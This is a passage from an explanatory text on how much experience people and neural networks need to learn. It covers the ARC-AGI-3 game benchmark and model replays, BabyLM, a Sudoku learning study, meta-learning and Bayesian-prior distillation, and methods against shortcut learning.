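Here $\alpha$ sets how far one result moves the estimate. The agent doesn't update the estimates of actions it didn't take. Suppose it can skip a gamble for 0 points or take it, with equal chances of winning 3 points and losing 1. The gamble is worth 1 point on average. But if $Q$ starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a loss on the first try lowers the estimate to −0.1. An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate will then never gamble again, so half of all such agents give up after one try. The agent corrects an estimate that is too high, because it keeps taking the action and collecting results, but it may never correct one that is too low.

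Engineers commonly prevent this by making the agent act at random some of the time. If it does so 5% of the time, it will still take the gamble about 25 times in every 1,000 choices, and its estimate will rise towards the true value. With the mushrooms, the same amount of random behaviour would lose about 25 points per 1,000 mushrooms, while learning the correct rule would gain 250.

But random tries aren't enough if the agent has only one estimate for all striped mushrooms. Eating a short one earns 1 point and eating a tall one loses 3, so the estimate stays near −1 however many it eats. To learn that the short ones are worth eating, it also has to keep track of height.

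## How much experience people and machines need

The gambling agent could correct its estimate by acting at random, but only after dozens of tries. People often seem to need far fewer tries than machines, although the size of the gap depends on what a researcher counts. A researcher can count the examples or actions a learner uses within a task, the experience it had before the task, or the computation or money it spends.

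Whether people or machines have had more experience can depend on how it is measured. In the experiment with the ring of pictures, the transformers trained on thousands of times as many trials as the people did. But the people already had decades of experience with pictures and numbers, while the transformers started from random weights. Machines don't always need more trials than people. The small networks that learned the exceptions among the bugs had exactly as many trials as people did.

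### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the ARC puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games. The foundation uses them to measure *action efficiency*, the number of moves a player needs to complete a level compared with the number people need. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, and the player isn't told what the keys do or how to win.

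According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games use only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and creatures with goals. They leave out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

An action is any move that affects the game. Restarting a level counts as one, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes, but reasoning and the use of software tools don't count. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and a model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

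$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and an unfinished level scores zero. In a game's average, the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on.

This makes low scores hard to interpret. In a game with six levels, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, using three times as many actions as a human, would score about 0.5%.

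To find $h$, the foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Its paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people usually tried each game, and each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes. The baseline for each level is the *upper median* of the players who finished it, which ARC Prize's documentation explains as the third-best player out of four or five. An earlier version of the score used the second-best player, so one lucky run could set the baseline.

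ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In the data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended with every level finished. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester scored 48%. The baseline therefore describes only the people who worked out a given level.

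### Winning a level with the wrong theory

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.40% or less. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their replays, and the reasoning that accompanied the moves, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It used AI coding tools to look for failures, and a person checked the findings.

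In a game called ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions with the false rule that a click teleported the character it controlled. The rule happened to work on that level, which contained no counterexample, so winning looked like confirmation, as a "yes" did to many students in the 2-4-6 task. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but Opus extended the rule to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

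The number of moves gave little sign of a problem. Opus scored 2.04% on ka59, which has seven levels, so the first is worth 1/28 of the total, or 3.6%. Working backwards from the score, the human baseline for that level must have been about 28 actions. On that level, Opus was only somewhat slower than a typical person who finished it.

People also got stuck early in ka59. Of the ten who tried it, three finished the game, but two cleared only the first level and three cleared none. The replays record only their moves, so we can't tell how many were following a false rule. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) could help answer this, because its participants say what they are thinking while they play. The researchers told them that a detailed commentary mattered more than finishing quickly, so their speed may not be typical.

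The most common failure in the models' replays was learning what a key did without learning what it was for. By its sixth action in the game cd82, Opus had seen that one key turned a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target pattern. Eight of 11 people copied the pattern in every level.

The models also mistook the games for others in their training data. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as though it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It based a whole theory of how to play on a slight resemblance and wasted actions testing that theory.

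ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled early on a false rule and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but had trouble committing to any of them. In the game ar25, it named the mirror effect that the game depends on, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's official run returned no reasoning, so these observations come from a separate run designed to make it output its reasoning.

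### Forgetting between moves

Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the *harness*, the software that passes each picture of a game to the model and returns its move. OpenAI investigated the official harness after a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes that went with them.

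OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test on its own model and didn't repeat it with GPT-5.5, so nobody knows how much of GPT-5.5's trouble came from forgetting. A low score on the official harness could reflect slow learning, poor memory or both. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considers such settings fair as long as nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all customers can use them.

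The visual format may also have held models back. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, finished every level of all five. The text versions aren't exact copies, because some puzzles depend on spatial layout. The official test also uses harder games than the public ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception isn't the limiting factor. On one version of the public game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the plain set-up and 97.1% with a harness that let it search its past moves using Python. Researchers had built that harness around three other public games. On bp35, which only 2 of 14 people finished, Opus scored 0% with and without the harness.

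### Fewer moves than people

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. The other used OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table also gives each run's cost to the nearest hundred dollars.

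| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
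| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference when Astra had to rely on its notes, but hardly any when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The standard harness is still the fairer way to compare models from different companies. The provider's harness is closer to how customers use the model, and probably closer to how people play, since the participants kept their memories between moves.

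With the provider's context management and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. This result contradicts that expectation, at least for games of this kind.

It is less clear that Astra *learned the rules* from fewer moves. The total includes both the moves a player uses to find out how a game works and the moves used to carry out a plan. A model that calculates the shortest route can therefore finish in fewer moves than a person who understood the game just as early.

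*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that writes search programs in Python and then makes many moves in a row. In one run it finished 143 of the 183 public levels, using a median of 0.77 times the baseline number of actions on those levels. Because the median leaves out the 40 levels it failed, it is weak evidence of how reliably the agent worked out the rules.

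This measure doesn't count reasoning between moves, so a model can consider hundreds of possibilities before pressing a key. People can also stop and think, but the participants had limited time and earned $5 for each game they finished, with no bonus for using fewer moves, so they had good reason to press a key and see what happened.

The games are also deterministic, meaning the same move in the same situation always has the same result. One try is therefore enough to learn what a move does in that situation. A single try of the gamble in the previous section was misleading half the time.

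The benchmark's score and ARC Prize's report on Astra also describe the human baseline differently. The score uses the upper median, while the report refers to the median among players who finished a level. With four players, the upper median is the third-best result, and an ordinary median is halfway between the second and third. This difference is probably too small to explain Astra's lead. Excluding people who never finished a level matters more, and it makes the baseline harder to beat.

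### What a learner already knows

ARC-AGI-3 counts every player's actions from zero, whatever the player already knows. Adults have decades of experience with objects that move, block each other and fall. Astra's prior knowledge comes from its training data, which ARC Prize's report doesn't describe.

*ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate millions of similar tasks and train a model on them, leaving it little to learn during the test. The foundation believes something like this happened with the older ARC puzzles, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 once translated the digits in a puzzle into the correct colours, though its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. To make such training harder, the foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores private and made them unlike the public ones. Even so, a low number of moves could come from fast learning, relevant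 earlier experience or both.

The difference in earlier experience is starkest for language. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, used estimates that a child hears 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 24 million to 84 million by the age of 12. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so this is at least 300,000 times as much language as a 12-year-old has heard.

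Comparing word counts leaves out part of the child's experience, because children see what people are talking about, act on it and get replies. Qwen3's training text also covered more than a hundred languages, computer code and a vast number of facts, which is more than any child learns.

The BabyLM competition tests how much text a model needs to learn language itself. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers report that the best entries in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words in the competition's tests, which mostly covered grammar and sentence understanding. A network can evidently learn much of a language's structure from about as many words as a child encounters.

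But a model trained on a limited number of words can still go through them repeatedly. Early entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked, and from 2025 the organisers allowed up to ten passes. Children can't replay a year of conversation, although they do hear favourite stories many times.

### One Sudoku technique

An older experiment shows the difference between seeing more examples and seeing the same ones more often. In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland (2021) taught the same Sudoku technique to adults and to a neural network. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. For each puzzle, the solver had to work out which digit belonged in one empty cell of a highlighted row or column. The technique is to find the digit that can't go in any other cell of that row or column,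 because the same digit elsewhere in the grid rules those cells out.

The researchers recruited 271 people online, screening out those with Sudoku experience. A tutorial walked each person through one example without stating the technique as a general rule. Each person then attempted 25 practice puzzles and saw an explanation after every wrong answer. The cell to fill in was the same in every practice puzzle, and the answer was always one of the same four digits. The 64 test puzzles varied the cell, the digits and whether the highlighted line was a row or a column.

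Only 88 people, about a third, learned to solve the puzzles consistently during practice, but they learned quickly. The researchers estimated that 32% of them were using a successful method from the first practice puzzle, 78% by the fifth and 93% by the tenth. These estimates assume that people switched suddenly from one method to another, which fitted their answers better than gradual improvement.

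The solvers also applied the technique well beyond their practice puzzles. New digits had no measurable effect. When the puzzle switched from a row to a column or vice versa, their accuracy started at about 85% and soon recovered, though they took about 25% longer at first.

Of the 183 people who didn't become solvers, 84 seemed to have settled on a false rule. Every puzzle contained two digits that appeared three times each, the right answer and a decoy, and these people seemed to be choosing between the two, which gives the right answer half the time. They kept doing so even though they had received an explanation of each mistake during the practice phase.

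Nam and McClelland trained a network designed for Sudoku on puzzles with the same restrictions as the practice puzzles. The network used the same weights for every cell, so what it learned about one cell applied to all of them. They then built a second version that also treated the nine digits as interchangeable.

| Learner | Different puzzles in training | Times it saw a puzzle | New positions | New digits |
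|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who became solvers | 25 and a tutorial | 25 and a tutorial | about 85% or more | about 85% or more |
| Original network | 300 | tens of thousands | nearly 100% | 0% |
| Network with interchangeable digits | 25 | 40,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The second network needed about as few different puzzles as the successful people did, but it needed far more repetition, with an average of 1,600 passes through each puzzle. The extra assumption about digits reduced the variety of examples the network needed, but it still learned in small steps by gradient descent.

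The comparison favours people in some ways, because it includes only the one-third of participants who succeeded, and because participants received explanations in English that the networks couldn't use. A current language model can read a tutorial in its prompt, so the figures better describe learning by gradient descent from random weights than today's AI in general.

The people also brought years of schooling to the task. None of the 40 participants who had taken neither algebra nor geometry in high school became solvers, though about 13 would have if schooling made no difference. This is only a correlation, and those 40 may have differed from the rest in other ways. But it fits Nam and McClelland's proposal that adults learn quickly from a few examples partly because they have spent years learning how to use instructions and explanations. If so, the experience people needed to learn the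 technique includes those years as well as the ten practice puzzles.

### The price of an answer

People appear much cheaper than Astra in the published costs for ARC-AGI-3. Astra's run with a score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the set's 55 games. People earned $115 for a 90-minute session, plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished. They attempted about nine games per session, which ARC Prize calculates as $12.78 per attempt, excluding the bonus.

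People don't finish every game they attempt. If they finish 42%, as they did with the public games, each finished game costs about $35. The games in Astra's run are harder, so each finished one probably costs more. Astra still cost up to ten times as much per game, and none of these figures includes the staff or the testing centre.

ARC Prize also makes a much more extreme comparison, based on the electricity a person's brain would use. It estimates that a brain uses 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which costs 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.067 cents for each game attempted. The foundation calls this a closer comparison with AI than the participants' fees, but it compares the cost of a brain's electricity with the full price of using a model, which may also have to cover chips, buildings and profit. A fair comparison of energy would need the electricity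 Astra used, which ARC Prize doesn't give.

With the provider's context management, Astra's runs cost less at each higher level of reasoning effort, from none to the maximum, probably because a model that thinks more makes fewer moves and so processes fewer pictures. Preserving Astra's reasoning made it more successful and also saved money. On games that it solved with both harnesses at the same effort, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the provider's version.

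These prices exclude costs from before the first game. The table leaves out the cost of training Astra, and ARC Prize's estimate for the brain covers only the session itself. At the same 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years, worth $700, and raising and educating the person costs far more.

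## Giving networks better priors and more telling examples

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, a network with suitable prior knowledge should learn quickly too. Engineers can build the knowledge in by hand, as Liu and colleagues did when they limited the orbit model to two past positions, but they have to know in advance what the network needs. They can also give the network the knowledge by training it on many related tasks, or choose training examples that are harder to fit with a false rule.

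### Practice on thousands of small tasks

*Meta-learning* trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each task, called an *episode*, has its own rule, a few examples of the rule and some test questions. In one version, gradient descent works at two levels, which *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) calls the inner and outer loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the network starts from the shared weights $\theta$ and takes one or more steps on the episode's examples:

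$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{examples}}(\theta)$$

In the outer loop, the computer changes the shared weights to lower the copy's loss on the test questions, then discards the copy:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \kappa\,\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{questions}}(\theta')$$

Here $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are step sizes. After thousands of episodes, a network that starts from $\theta$ should be able to learn a new rule of the same kind in a few steps.

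Another version trains a transformer without an inner loop. The transformer receives an episode's examples and a question together, and learns to give the answer. Because the rule changes between episodes, memorised answers don't help, and the network has to learn to infer each rule from the examples in its input. Engineers then freeze its weights and give it new tasks.

In such training, the frequency of each rule in the episodes acts as its prior. In the number game, for example, suppose half of the episodes use the rule "powers of two" and half use "even numbers", with examples drawn at random from the numbers that fit. The examples 16 and 8 will come from a powers-of-two episode about 69 times as often as from an even-numbers one. The number 10 therefore fits the rule in about 1.4% of the episodes with those examples, so the network minimizes its loss by giving 10 a 1.4% probability of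 fitting, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives. If even-numbers episodes were 69 times as common as the others, the best answer would be 50%.

### Fourteen instructions

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used the second version to teach a transformer to follow instructions in invented languages. In the language they tested on people, four words stood for coloured circles, such as "dax" for red and "zup" for yellow. Three other words were functions. "Fep" repeated the preceding colour three times, "blicket" put one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swapped what came before and after it. People saw 14 instructions with their answers and then had to answer ten new ones. "Zup" appeared only by itself in the examples, so to answer "zup fep" people had to combine two words they had learned separately.

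The 25 participants gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time. About a quarter of their errors came from a false rule that each word stands for one circle, as if "fep" were another colour. In a separate test, 29 people guessed the meanings of invented instructions without seeing any examples, and 18 of them followed the same rule, so it seems to be a prior that people bring to the task.

The transformer trained on 100,000 episodes, each with a different set of rules, and none used the rules in the test. The best of ten runs got every test instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time. This was close to the human figure, partly because the researchers had replaced some of the right answers in training with typical human mistakes, at about the rate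 people made them.

So after extensive practice with similar languages, a network can learn a new one from as few examples as people do. Each practice episode had up to 24 examples, and training went through all the episodes 50 times, for a total of up to 120 million presentations of examples.

### Outside the practised range

Lake and Baroni presented their network as an answer to a 1988 challenge from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They had argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that neural networks don't explain such connections. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) objected that the meta-trained network still didn't combine words reliably.

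In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested this more thoroughly. They took the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on right answers and gave it 100 new instructions built from the same three functions, trying each with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 instructions right with every pairing, 24 with some pairings and 25 with none. It could answer "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but when "dax" replaced the first "zup", it was right in only 46% of pairings. Its accuracy on the changed instruction was 62% when "zup" meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although the rules don't depend on the choice of colour.

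The functions in the training episodes had always produced between two and eight circles. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "fep" to mean "repeat nine times", the network couldn't learn it, and it couldn't learn "repeat once" either. They also trained new networks on episodes that left out functions producing four circles. These networks couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", though their training had included functions that produced fewer circles and functions that produced more.

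Lake and Baroni themselves wrote that meta-learning would not carry over to episodes unlike those in training. *From Frege to chatGPT* gives two possible interpretations of this limit. People may be able to generalise to truly unfamiliar tasks, in which case the network is a poor model of them. Or people, like the network, may rely on earlier practice and generalise only to tasks that are similar enough to old ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to easily learn "repeat four times" after practising with other numbers, but they didn't test this on people.

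### Putting a Bayesian prior into a network

In Lake and Baroni's experiment, the prior resulted from how they generated episodes. McCoy and Griffiths, in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), started from an existing Bayesian model and tried to transfer its prior to a network, a process they called *distillation*. The Bayesian model learned *formal languages*, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as $a^n b^n$ (any number of a's followed by the same number of b's). Its prior favoured languages with short definitions.

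The researchers drew languages from this prior and trained an LSTM on 25,000 episodes, using the two-level version of meta-learning. They then trained it briefly on each of 56 test languages. It scored about as well as the Bayesian model and far better than an ordinary LSTM.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network doesn't contain a prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian learner weighs a rule's prior against its fit to the data, however long it computes. Meta-training gives the network good starting weights, which can make a real difference, as they did in the two-feature model when the intended feature's weight started at 0.8. But the loss still measures only fit to the data, so nothing in it keeps the weights near their starting values. The original procedure used 6 to 15 passes through the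 training strings. When Well and colleagues continued to 55, the loss on new strings rose, most clearly for languages with a wide variety of strings.

They also questioned the scores, which depended on the 25 most common strings in each language. For $a^n b^n$, those are the strings with $n$ from 1 to 25. After training on 1,000 strings, none with $n$ above 16, the network had a perfect score, but it stopped predicting the end of the string correctly beyond $n = 38$. The data-generating rule produces a string that long only about once in five million draws, so even a large ordinary test would miss the error.

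These results show that the network didn't learn to count without limit, but that meta-learning helped somewhat, since the network continued the pattern to more than twice the longest $n$ it had seen in that language. With only ten training strings, none above $n = 4$, it predicted the end of the string correctly up to $n = 51$.

### A model of people's answers

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, used distillation for a different purpose, to predict people's answers. They first trained a transformer on episodes drawn from a Bayesian model, with everything in its input, and then fine-tuned it on people's answers. After the first stage, the network's predictions for new sets of numbers in the number game had a correlation of 0.997 with those of the Bayesian model.

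For the instruction task, the first stage used 100,000 episodes. The researchers then had 166 new participants each learn one of eight new rule systems, and fine-tuned the network on their answers. They tested it on the answers people gave for the original language in the 2023 experiment. The table gives the logarithm of the probability each model assigned to all of the human answers in a test. Within a row, numbers closer to zero are better, but numbers in different rows aren't comparable.

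| Task | Bayesian model | Distillation alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| "Wudsy" rules | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Shepard's categories | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
| Instructions | not computed | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

The two stages together did best on every task. Fine-tuning alone did worst, by a wide margin on the instructions task, where 166 people's answers were far too few to train 30 million weights from scratch.

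Some of the gain, however, is possible without a neural network. For the number game, the researchers also fitted the Bayesian model to people's answers, letting every rule have its own prior and probability for each number. This gave a score of −28,737, achieving about four-fifths of the hybrid's improvement. On the instructions, the hybrid did only slightly better than Lake and Baroni's network with human mistakes added by hand (−343.6 against −349.2). Its main advantage there is that nobody had to specify the mistakes.

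A network can get better at predicting people's answers without getting better at learning the intended rule. The researchers had chosen the eight rule systems because the distilled networks already answered all of their test instructions correctly. Wherever people's answers differed from the network's, the people were wrong, so fine-tuning taught the network to make similar errors. In the number game, the Bayesian model ranked "multiples of 6" highest for 66 and 78, but the fine-tuned network, like the people, leaned towards "even numbers". On the "wudsy" rules, fine-tuning improved the network's predictions of people, but the network got 69% of labels right both before and after.

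The hybrid shows what people's priors might be like, but not how people got them. Lake and colleagues say that their two stages aren't a theory of how children develop.

### Patterns without the rule

Meta-learning can also give a network a different prior from the one the researchers meant to teach. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a game on a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles. The player uncovers tiles one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. On each set of boards, the red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a symmetrical pattern or a rectangle.

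An agent that does well on new boards might have learned the rule, or it might have learned which tiles tend to be red near which others. To tell these apart, the researchers made a second set of boards for each rule, which they called *metamers*:

1. They trained a network to predict the colour of one hidden tile from the other 48, using boards that followed the rule.
2. They started with a board of random colours, hid one tile, and recoloured it at random using the network's probabilities.
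3. They did this for every tile on the board, and repeated the whole process 20 times.

The finished boards had nearly the same statistics as the originals, including the number of red tiles and how often neighbouring tiles matched, but no rule had generated them. A player who uses the rule should do better on the original boards, while one who relies on local statistics should do about equally well on both.

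The researchers tested 800 people, with 50 in each condition, and trained separate agents on each set of boards. Overall, people did better on the original boards and agents did better on the metamers. Agents with three other architectures, including a transformer, also did better on the metamers. On one partly uncovered symmetrical board, the agent chose a tile that had to be blue because of the symmetry, while most people chose one that had to be red.

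There were exceptions on both sides. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on their metamers, and the main agent did better on the original boards for rectangles and crosses. The agents also had an advantage on metamers, because they had practised on millions of them and the people had practised on none. A neural network's predictions shaped the metamers, so those boards may also contain patterns that networks learn easily. The agents' failure on the original boards is therefore stronger evidence than their success on the metamers. The result is a reason to interpret test scores carefully, but it doesn't measure current models, because these agents were small and trained on one game.

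### Adding counterexamples

Engineers can also add counterexamples to the training data without changing the network's prior, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels.

In the SCAN test, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions, but its training data show "jump" only by itself. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of new commands with "jump" wrong. Lake and Baroni swapped the meanings of words from one training episode to the next, so that "walk" might mean JUMP in one and LOOK in another. Each swap was a counterexample to any meaning the network had memorised, so it had to learn to work out meanings from the examples in each episode. The error rate fell to 0.22%.

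The method fails on kinds of cases that the added examples leave out. The same network failed on every SCAN command that required a longer answer than any in training, because swapping words doesn't produce longer answers. The lack of four-circle functions had a similar effect, as did the lack of passive sentences in the training data that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen gave BERT.

### Varying the environment

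When nobody can produce counterexamples on purpose, data from several places may help. Suppose a bird's shape gives the right label 85% of the time at each of two reserves, because some birds are partly hidden. The background is right 95% of the time at one reserve and 85% at the other. If the reserves supply equal numbers of photographs, the background is right 90% of the time overall, so ordinary training makes a network rely more on the background. Shape has the same error rate at both reserves, so a training method that penalises differences in error rate between them will make the network rely more on shape.

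One method of this type, EIIL, guesses which environment each example came from when nobody has recorded it. In a comparison by Fazla and Hashemi, its accuracy in the worst group was higher than that of ordinary training on coloured digits (72.8% against 56.6%) but lower on Waterbirds (77.2% against 81.2%). Fazla and Hashemi took the EIIL figures from earlier work, so differences in set-up may explain part of both gaps.

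Varied environments don't help if the shortcut is equally reliable in all of them. If the background predicted the right answer 90% of the time at both reserves, comparing them would give no reason to reject it. The method can also reject the intended rule if, say, fog makes shapes harder to see at one reserve.

### Giving rare examples more weight

A dataset may already contain counterexamples, but too few to have much influence. Multiplying their loss by a constant $u$ has the same effect on the average gradient as including each of them $u$ times. In the two-feature model, this changes the share of examples that fit the shortcut from $\alpha$ to

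$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + u(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $u = 19$, $\alpha'$ is 0.5. The factor $2\alpha'-1$ is then zero, so a spurious weight that starts at zero stays there, however strong the feature is.

To use this directly, engineers need to know which examples are counterexamples. Fazla and Hashemi found likely counterexamples without such labels. They trained one network to rely on the shortcut as much as possible by giving more weight to the examples it already fit easily. They then froze it and trained a second network, whose output they added to the first one's. Gradient starvation, usually a problem, helps here because the examples that the shortcut gets right hardly affect the second network.

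The researchers used each example's average loss in the two networks to choose 10% of the training data. They kept examples that the shortcut got wrong, then filled any remaining places with others. A new network, trained in the ordinary way on this selection, gave these results:

| Dataset | Worst group, all data | Worst group, selected 10% | Average, all data | Average, selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
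| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% | 91.8% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.9% |

Using less data doesn't explain the improvement, since training on a random 10% of the data gave only 62.2% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds. The improvement came with a drop of about five points in average accuracy on Waterbirds, which is a real drawback if the network will mostly see birds on their usual backgrounds.

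The method assumes that networks learn the shortcut before the intended rule. If the intended feature is easier to learn, the first network will learn that instead, and the selection will favour examples that seem to break the intended rule, such as mislabelled photographs. Weighting also becomes less effective once a network has memorised its training data, as Sagawa and colleagues found on Waterbirds. On the coloured digits, where only 0.5% of training examples were counterexamples, their method reached 58.7%, barely better than ordinary training, even though it had the group labels.

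### When a helpful prior misleads

*Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* gives the example of an Italian speaker learning Spanish. Guessing that a Spanish word resembles the Italian one often works, but fails for "dog", which is "cane" in Italian and "perro" in Spanish. Similarly, the one-word, one-circle rule, which assumes that each new word names one thing, helps people learn "dax" and "zup" but misleads them about "fep".

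Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it takes to overcome a misleading prior. Suppose a learner starts out thinking "even numbers" is 1,000 times as likely as "powers of two". The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour "powers of two" by about 4,800 to 1, so the learner ends up preferring it by 4.8 to 1. But if the prior for "powers of two" is zero, no number of examples can make the learner consider it. A meta-trained network can have much the same problem with a rule that never appeared in its training, as Lake and Baroni's network did with "repeat nine times".

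A wider range of practice tasks seems likely to help, but the mixture matters too. In Lake and Baroni's episodes, functions that produced few circles were more common than those that produced many. When Goodale and Mascarenhas made every length from two to eight equally common, the new network had trouble learning any of them. Lake and colleagues found that broader priors tended to help their hybrid model, though only in informal experiments that they haven't yet confirmed.
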